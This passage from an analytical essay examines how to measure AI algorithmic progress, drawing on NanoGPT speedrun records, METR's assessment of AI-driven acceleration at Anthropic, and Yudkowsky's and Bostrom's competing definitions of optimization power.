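Companies do not publish who found each improvement, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, does. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach used this contest to estimate efficiency gains for GPT-2-style models. Its record table, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the contributors to each record. The first record is 45 minutes, set in May 2024 by Karpathy and other contributors to a program called llm.c. By June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds, according to a post on Backlist (2026), a site that collects links. That is a 35-fold speed-up in about two years.

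Credit for the records is hard to divide, even with a name and date for each one, because most of the early records came from techniques that other people had already published. Of the 31-fold speed-up in the first 77 records, imported techniques account for 6.7×, substantial adaptations of existing work for 3.0×, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6×. On a log scale, the original ideas supplied only about 14% of the gain. Record 12, for example, cut the training time considerably by adopting FlexAttention, a new software tool. The table credits the person who added FlexAttention to the program, not the engineers who spent far longer building the tool.

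Some of the original ideas are important. Moonshot AI later used Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, to train Kimi K2, a vastly larger model. This supports the view that small experiments can produce recipes for the frontier, although one success does not show how many of the contest's tricks fail at scale.

Two prolific contributors to the contest recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each percentage point. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. The weight of labour therefore seems high in this contest. But a full run takes less than two minutes, so experiments need very little compute. The same person might name compute as the bottleneck at a company where a serious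 test takes thousands of chips.

AI systems first appeared in the record table in late 2025. By March 2026, four records credited both an AI agent and a human contributor. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The table does not show how closely people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

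Humans play a smaller role in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which also reports the compute used. For two weeks, the company let two coding agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on a separate track of the speedrun. Entrants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 chip-hours, and the Claude agent lowered the record by 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 steps to 2,930. In June, an AI system from the company Recursive took the record on the main track, cutting the time by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to the 77.34 above.

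To test how far agents get on a given budget, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. The two best found speed-ups of 1% to 1.5% that held up on retesting. People would have needed very roughly $2,500 to $3,750 of labour for the same gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found savings cheaply at first, but that their returns then fell off much faster than people's do. The agents' costs were also divided differently from people's. Most of the money went on experiment compute, which took 70% to 90% of most agents' budgets, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips.

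### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence of how much AI systems contribute at a leading company, which a contest for tiny models cannot show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

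The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR still estimates about twice the earlier pace, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

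METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% is much harder for outsiders to check than the doubling because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the argument.

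In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of a recent gain is human

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace doubles from 1 to 2, the acceleration is 1 and AI accounts for 0.8 of it, or 40% of total progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimates into a pace that AI alone makes 1.7 times the historical one. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

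AI's share of recipe progress is larger than its share of total progress, because some of the total comes from growing training compute. Suppose that compute supplied half of the old pace and still supplies the same amount, so that the whole acceleration comes from better recipes. With METR's 80%, the arithmetic is:

| New pace (old pace = 1) | Recipe progress now | Part due to AI | AI's share of recipe progress |
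|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 64% |

METR's central estimate is that 53% of Anthropic's current recipe progress would not be happening without AI systems. The remainder depends on experiment compute and purchased data as well as people. Much of the 53% would probably also disappear without researchers to set the agents' goals and judge their results, so the figure is not the share of improvements that AI systems found on their own.

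Cotra uses the doubling to estimate how much more productive labour has become. If recipes are improving two to three times as fast, and labour and experiment compute have equal weight, then labour must have become four to nine times as productive, because effort rises only as the square root of labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

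This result depends on labour's unknown weight s, as the company example did. For recipes to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to become about 3 times as productive if s is 0.8, 6 times if s is 0.5, and 16 times if s is one third. If compute and labour were perfect complements, no increase in labour would be enough. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the strictest form of the compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic's experiment compute also started growing much faster. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

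Direct evidence on productivity supports the same conclusion but does not give a precise figure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output, though others at METR disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times among Anthropic's staff earlier in 2026, and describes the Anthropic figure as very likely an overestimate.

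AI labour also makes it harder to separate labour from compute. Whitfill and Wu treat the AI workforce as the number of copies a company can run. That number is the company's inference compute (the compute for running models rather than training them) multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and divided by the compute one copy needs. A company that wants more of this labour buys chips or improves its recipes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Part of what a growth account would now count as research labour is therefore compute, and its productivity depends on recipes that people and machines found earlier.

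The meaning of an efficiency estimate therefore depends heavily on its date. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, so AI systems contributed almost nothing as researchers to any recipe progress they measured, though experiment compute contributed a lot. A similar estimate for 2026 would combine the work of people and AI systems, and separating the two would require information that Anthropic has mostly kept confidential and other companies have not published.

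## Whether efficiency gains measure optimization power

Even if an analyst could separate the work of people, AI systems and experiment compute, an efficiency gain would measure only what the search for better recipes achieved. Whether it also measures how much optimization the search performed depends on how "optimization" is defined. Of the two best-known definitions, one measures how good the result is and the other measures how much work went into it.

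### Counting bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimization power by its results in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by what the optimizer wants. Then find the fraction p that rank at least as high as the outcome it reached:

optimization power in bits = log₂(1/p)

An outcome in the top half counts as one bit, one in the top quarter as two bits, and one in the top millionth as about 20. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good.

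Calculating optimization power requires an outcome, a preference ordering, and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a simple count if the list is finite. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals of this kind, replaces the measure with a default distribution. This distribution describes what one would expect to happen if the optimizer did nothing or took some default action.

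The number of bits can depend greatly on the baseline. If the baseline is every program someone could type at random, even a bad recipe has a huge number of bits, because almost none of those programs trains a working model. If the baseline is what would happen without any research, the company keeps last year's recipe. Repeated runs of that recipe differ only slightly by chance, so even a modest saving is extremely improbable and again has many bits. The number is much smaller if the baseline is the set of ideas a competent researcher would think of testing. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to judge solutions against this last kind of baseline, so they give little credit for an "obvious" solution that a chimpanzee would find very hard. The examples below also use the researcher's baseline.

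### Design effort and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "optimization power" for the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Bostrom relates it to progress with an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is a system's resistance to improvement. *Summary*, a digest of the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), defines it as the optimization power needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

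Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* calls the definition empty because it relies on equally vague terms. That seems too harsh, since design effort has a meaning outside the equation. One can count researchers and chips, even if it is hard to weight them by quality.

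The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of the book, defends the equation. It calls Bostrom's mathematics a toy model, "intended for illustration only," and argues that imprecise quantities can still be useful. Its example is a Sumerian merchant who sees the first writing and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The merchant couldn't measure that level, but the prediction would still have been better than expecting nothing to change. This is a reasonable defence of Bostrom's argument that progress could accelerate, but it doesn't help divide optimization into percentages.

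One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay separates power from effort. An observer can judge a mind's power from its effects on the world without knowing how it searches, whereas effort depends on the search method and the resources it uses. In these terms, Yudkowsky's definition is about power and Bostrom's is about effort.

### The allocation argument

The debate over Pope's comparison with evolution depends partly on how the optimization in AI development divides between the search for recipes and gradient descent. Estimates of algorithmic progress seem to provide the answer:

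1. The growth of effective compute splits into a part from training compute and a part from recipes.
2. The compute part measures the optimization that gradient descent performs.
3. The recipe part measures the optimization that the research process performs.
4. The split therefore shows how optimization is allocated between gradient descent and research.

With the 42% share for recipes that follows from Ho and colleagues' estimate, research would perform 42% of the optimization.

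### Switching off gradient descent

The recipe does not contribute a separate amount of optimization to the finished model, because the recipe and gradient descent depend on each other. If a developer used the best recipe but switched off gradient descent, the weights would keep their random starting values. If the model then spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss would be ln 50,000, or about 10.8, compared with a predicted 2.0 for Gopher. A better recipe would not help, because the model would learn nothing. Gradient descent also needs the recipe, which supplies the network it adjusts and the text it learns from.

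This does not refute the claim that effective compute splits into two parts. That claim is about growth, and logarithms can divide growth if the recipe's gain is the same at every scale, which is roughly true of two similar recipes a few months apart. But this splits only the growth in effective compute, and treating it as a split of optimization requires the other premises.

Those premises must also specify how many times to count the research. Yudkowsky describes a similar problem with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimization once, but the machine had to optimize each game individually. Similarly, researchers find a recipe once, but gradient descent starts again from random weights in every training run. If a company uses the recipe for fifty runs instead of one, gradient descent does fifty times as much work, while the researchers' work and the recipe's efficiency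 gain stay the same.

### Operations are effort, savings are effects

Training compute counts arithmetic operations, and those operations need not optimize anything. If a developer sets the learning rate to zero, a run with N parameters and D tokens still uses about 6ND operations, but the weights never change. A developer who follows Hoffmann and colleagues' advice would use a hundredfold increase in compute to train ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text. It is unclear whether adjusting ten times as many weights amounts to ten times as much optimization.

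In practice, nobody trains a large model with a learning rate of zero. With a sensible, fixed recipe, more compute reliably lowers the loss, so compute can at least be used to rank training runs by optimization power. But a ranking isn't enough to calculate what share of progress came from compute and what share from researchers.

Yudkowsky's definition would give very different shares. Suppose a trained network labels 60 of 100 test images correctly, with 1,000 possible labels for each image. The chance of doing at least that well by random guessing is about 1 in 10¹⁵², or roughly 500 bits. Picking the best of 10,000 recipes takes only about 13 bits, so research would account for less than 3% of the total. If the test had 200 images and the network got 120 right, the training result would be about 1,000 bits and research's share would halve, although neither the training nor the research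 had changed. The calculation also counts everything the trained network can do as gradient descent's contribution, including what it could do only because of a good recipe.

The allocation argument also compares two different kinds of quantity. Training compute is an input, and so a measure of effort, while the efficiency gain is an effect, measured by the compute it saves. A gardener who needs forty hours to dig a trench with an old spade might need only ten with a new one. The efficiency gain is a factor of 4 whether the toolmaker spent an afternoon or ten years designing the new spade.

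Comparing the compute used by the researchers' search with the compute used by final training runs gives another answer. If OpenAI's experiments used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024, as one estimate suggests, then the search used nine times as much compute as the final training runs. But most experiments consist of training small models, so much of that compute also went to gradient descent, and an analyst could credit it to either the researchers or gradient descent.

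### A doubling is not a bit

A doubling of effective compute is not equivalent to a bit of selection, because two searches of the same size could easily produce very different gains. Ho and colleagues' gain of 22,000× is 14.4 doublings, and picking the best of 22,000 ideas takes 14.4 bits, but the two numbers match only because both are the base-2 logarithm of 22,000.

Suppose a laboratory has a large supply of ideas for changing its recipe, and their gains, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The best of 100 ideas typically ranks in about the top 1% of all the ideas, which is 6.6 bits of optimization power. The best of 10,000 typically ranks in about the top 0.01%, which is 13.3 bits. Searching 10,000 ideas instead of 100 therefore adds about 6.6 bits, however much the ideas vary in quality.

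The extra gain does depend on how much they vary. On average, the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above it, a difference of 1.34. In terms of compute,

extra gain = 2^(1.34 × standard deviation in doublings)

| Standard deviation of ideas | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Extra gain from the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
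| Half a doubling | 2.4× | 3.8× | 1.6× |
| One doubling | 5.7× | 14× | 2.5× |
| Two doublings | 32× | 208× | 6.4× |

The same 6.6 bits of selection produce a 1.6× gain in the first row and a 6.4× gain in the last. A laboratory that tests 100 varied ideas ends up with a 32× gain, while one that tests 10,000 similar ideas ends up with 3.8×. An analyst who assumed that bigger gains meant more selection would wrongly conclude that the first laboratory had done more of it.

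The number of bits can stay the same while the number of doublings changes, because bits depend only on an idea's rank. If the top-ranked idea saved twice as much compute, it would still rank first and have the same number of bits.

Even within one field, the number of bits per doubling is not constant. With a standard deviation of one doubling, the figures are:

| Gain of the chosen idea | Share of ideas at least as good | Bits |
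|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16% | 2.7 |
| 4× | 2.3% | 5.5 |
| 8× | 0.13% | 9.5 |
| 16× | 0.003% | 14.9 |

Going from 2× to 4× takes 2.8 more bits, and going from 8× to 16× takes 5.4.

The allocation argument would be correct on this point in one case, where gains follow a power law, so that each doubling of the gain makes ideas rarer by the same factor. Every doubling then takes the same number of bits, which is exactly one if ideas become half as common each time.

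A power law may even describe the gains better than a normal distribution does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2×, and every once in a while of about 10×. If gains were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling, about one idea in 44 would reach 2×, but fewer than one in ten billion would reach 10×. However, Amodei describes only the successes and gives no numerical frequencies, so nobody outside the companies can tell from his description whether a doubling represents half a bit of optimization power or three bits.

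It also matters whether a laboratory tests its ideas in one batch or in successive rounds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and how many of them have to happen one after another. If the gains from ideas have a standard deviation of half a doubling, testing 100 ideas in one batch and keeping the best yields 2.4×. The laboratory could instead run ten rounds of ten ideas, adopting the best from each round before starting the next. If new ideas stay as good and their gains multiply fully, which real ones often don't, the result is about 200×. Both approaches use 100 trials, but the second picks one combination out of ten billion, which gives five times as many bits (33 instead of 6.6) and about six times as many doublings.

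### One lucky idea and ten thousand trials

A researcher tries their first idea, and it makes the recipe 3.8 times as efficient. A company tests 10,000 ideas of the same kind, and the best of them also gives 3.8×. The company has applied far more optimization power by Bostrom's definition, but the two results have the same number of bits by Yudkowsky's, because they rank equally high among the possible outcomes. The efficiency gain is also the same, so in this case it agrees with Yudkowsky's measure and doesn't reflect the difference in Bostrom's.

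The difference would show up if they tried again. The lucky researcher should expect no gain from the next idea, since the average idea does nothing. The company should expect another 3.8× if it has another 10,000 ideas as good as the first 10,000. A third researcher might have such good judgement that their first idea usually works. That researcher has a lot of power and uses little effort, but after a single success nobody could distinguish them from the lucky one.

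Luck is a problem for estimates based on the history of language models, because much of the measured gain may come from very few discoveries. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a log scale, most of the recipe part comes from one change, and luck has had little chance to average out. This is less of a problem for a company that finds dozens of small improvements a year.

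### Inferring effort from a rate of progress

On Bostrom's definition, an efficiency gain reveals optimization power only if one already knows the recalcitrance:

optimization power = rate of improvement × recalcitrance

Bostrom suggests solving the equation for recalcitrance instead, using measurements of design effort and the rate of improvement. In the allocation argument, only the rate is known. A doubling of recipe efficiency in a year could be the work of ten people in a new field or a thousand in a mature one.

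Progress can stay steady while the effort behind it grows, so the rate of progress alone is a poor measure of effort. Thorstad cites an economic study of Moore's law, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual pace because companies put in roughly 18 times as much labour and capital.

Farming is a similar case. Developed countries' spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Taking spending as the measure of effort,

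change in recalcitrance = 1.60 / 0.85 ≈ 1.9

so recalcitrance nearly doubled in twenty years. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, looks at renewable energy, where government funding jumped around 1980 after an oil crisis. Its author found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which follow almost straight lines. The comparison is informal and doesn't allow for delays between spending and results, but it is another warning against inferring effort from a smooth trend.

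Benthall shows how strongly forecasts depend on recalcitrance. If a system devotes its intelligence to improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a constant amount per year. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could rise this way. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns explicitly, and *Superintelligence 6* lists several kinds of improvement that have them.

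For AI recipes, people disagree about recalcitrance itself. Byrnes describes one view that machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, at least until a new paradigm comes along. The other view is that many improvements remain, which will take thousands of person-years to find and together are worth orders of magnitude. Even an enormous effort produces almost no gain near a ceiling, so a year of slow progress could mean either that researchers made little effort or that they were already close to one. Some ceilings are certain, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit of memory.

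Whether recalcitrance is rising, falling or constant depends on the unit of progress. Suppose that recipe efficiency doubles every year with constant research effort and training compute. If the unit is a doubling, each year brings the same improvement, so recalcitrance is constant. If the unit is a FLOP of effective compute, each year's improvement is twice as large as the last, so recalcitrance halves every year. The economists' r avoids part of this problem by comparing growth rates, but estimating it requires a separate measure of effort, which is what the allocation argument is used to infer.

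### Gains from a frozen recipe

Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2017 and has not changed its recipe since. It has no research staff and buys more chips every year. The transformer's lead over an LSTM grows with compute, so on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the recipe part of the company's effective compute gains 2.2 doublings by 2023. Under the allocation argument, these doublings would count as the work of the company's research process, even though it no longer has one.

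Comparing each year's models with the previous year's recipe removes this spurious gain, but the measured rate of progress still depends on the reference recipe, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* emphasizes. The amount of optimization a company's researchers performed in a given year can't depend on which old model an analyst later chooses as the reference.

Measured efficiency can improve for a frozen recipe, without any research effort. It can also stay flat despite a large research effort. Byrnes compares the engineers who keep ever larger clusters of chips busy to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

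### When the effect is what matters

Despite these faults, efficiency gains have the big practical advantage of being measurable. Hernandez and Brown measured them with mostly public code. By contrast, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, and Bostrom's version has no units. Efficiency gains also let researchers compare very different discoveries, such as a new optimizer and a better ratio of text to parameters, on one scale.

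In the essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei describes this scale in money. With a "compute multiplier" of 2, a company can score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The saving is worth the same to the company whether the idea came from luck, genius or ten thousand failed experiments.

The gain can serve as a rough guide to effort over short periods. If a laboratory looks for the same kinds of improvement in two consecutive years, and good ideas have not become noticeably harder to find, then a much larger gain in the second year probably means that it searched more or better. Luck mostly averages out when there are many small improvements. These conditions are plausible from one year to the next, but much less so over the decade that Ho and colleagues studied, when the field changed its main architecture and grew enormously.

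Effect is what matters for questions about what a recipe makes possible:

- How much would it cost to train today's model with last year's recipe?
- How capable a model could a developer train next year if its supply of chips stopped growing and recipes kept improving at the current rate?
- If a law applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute, how quickly will the models below that line improve?

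Answering each question still requires the right measure of efficiency gains. The legal question, for example, is about the best model that a fixed amount of compute can produce, so it depends on an estimate of frontier progress at that scale. But none of the questions requires knowing how the improvements came about.

Other questions depend on the search that produced the gain. A manager who wants to know what twice as many researchers would achieve needs to know the recalcitrance as well as the gain. Forecasting whether progress will continue requires knowing whether it came from one lucky discovery or from a method that keeps producing discoveries.

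The dispute over Pope's comparison with evolution concerns both the effects of optimization and the amount of it. Estimates of efficiency gains are relevant to one possible effect, how large a sudden jump in AI capabilities new recipes could cause. But Pope's claim that AI development is much less lopsided than evolution is about how much optimization happens at each level. Testing this claim would require knowing how many recipes developers try, how much compute they use on each trial, and how much of what a model learns in one run carries over to the next.
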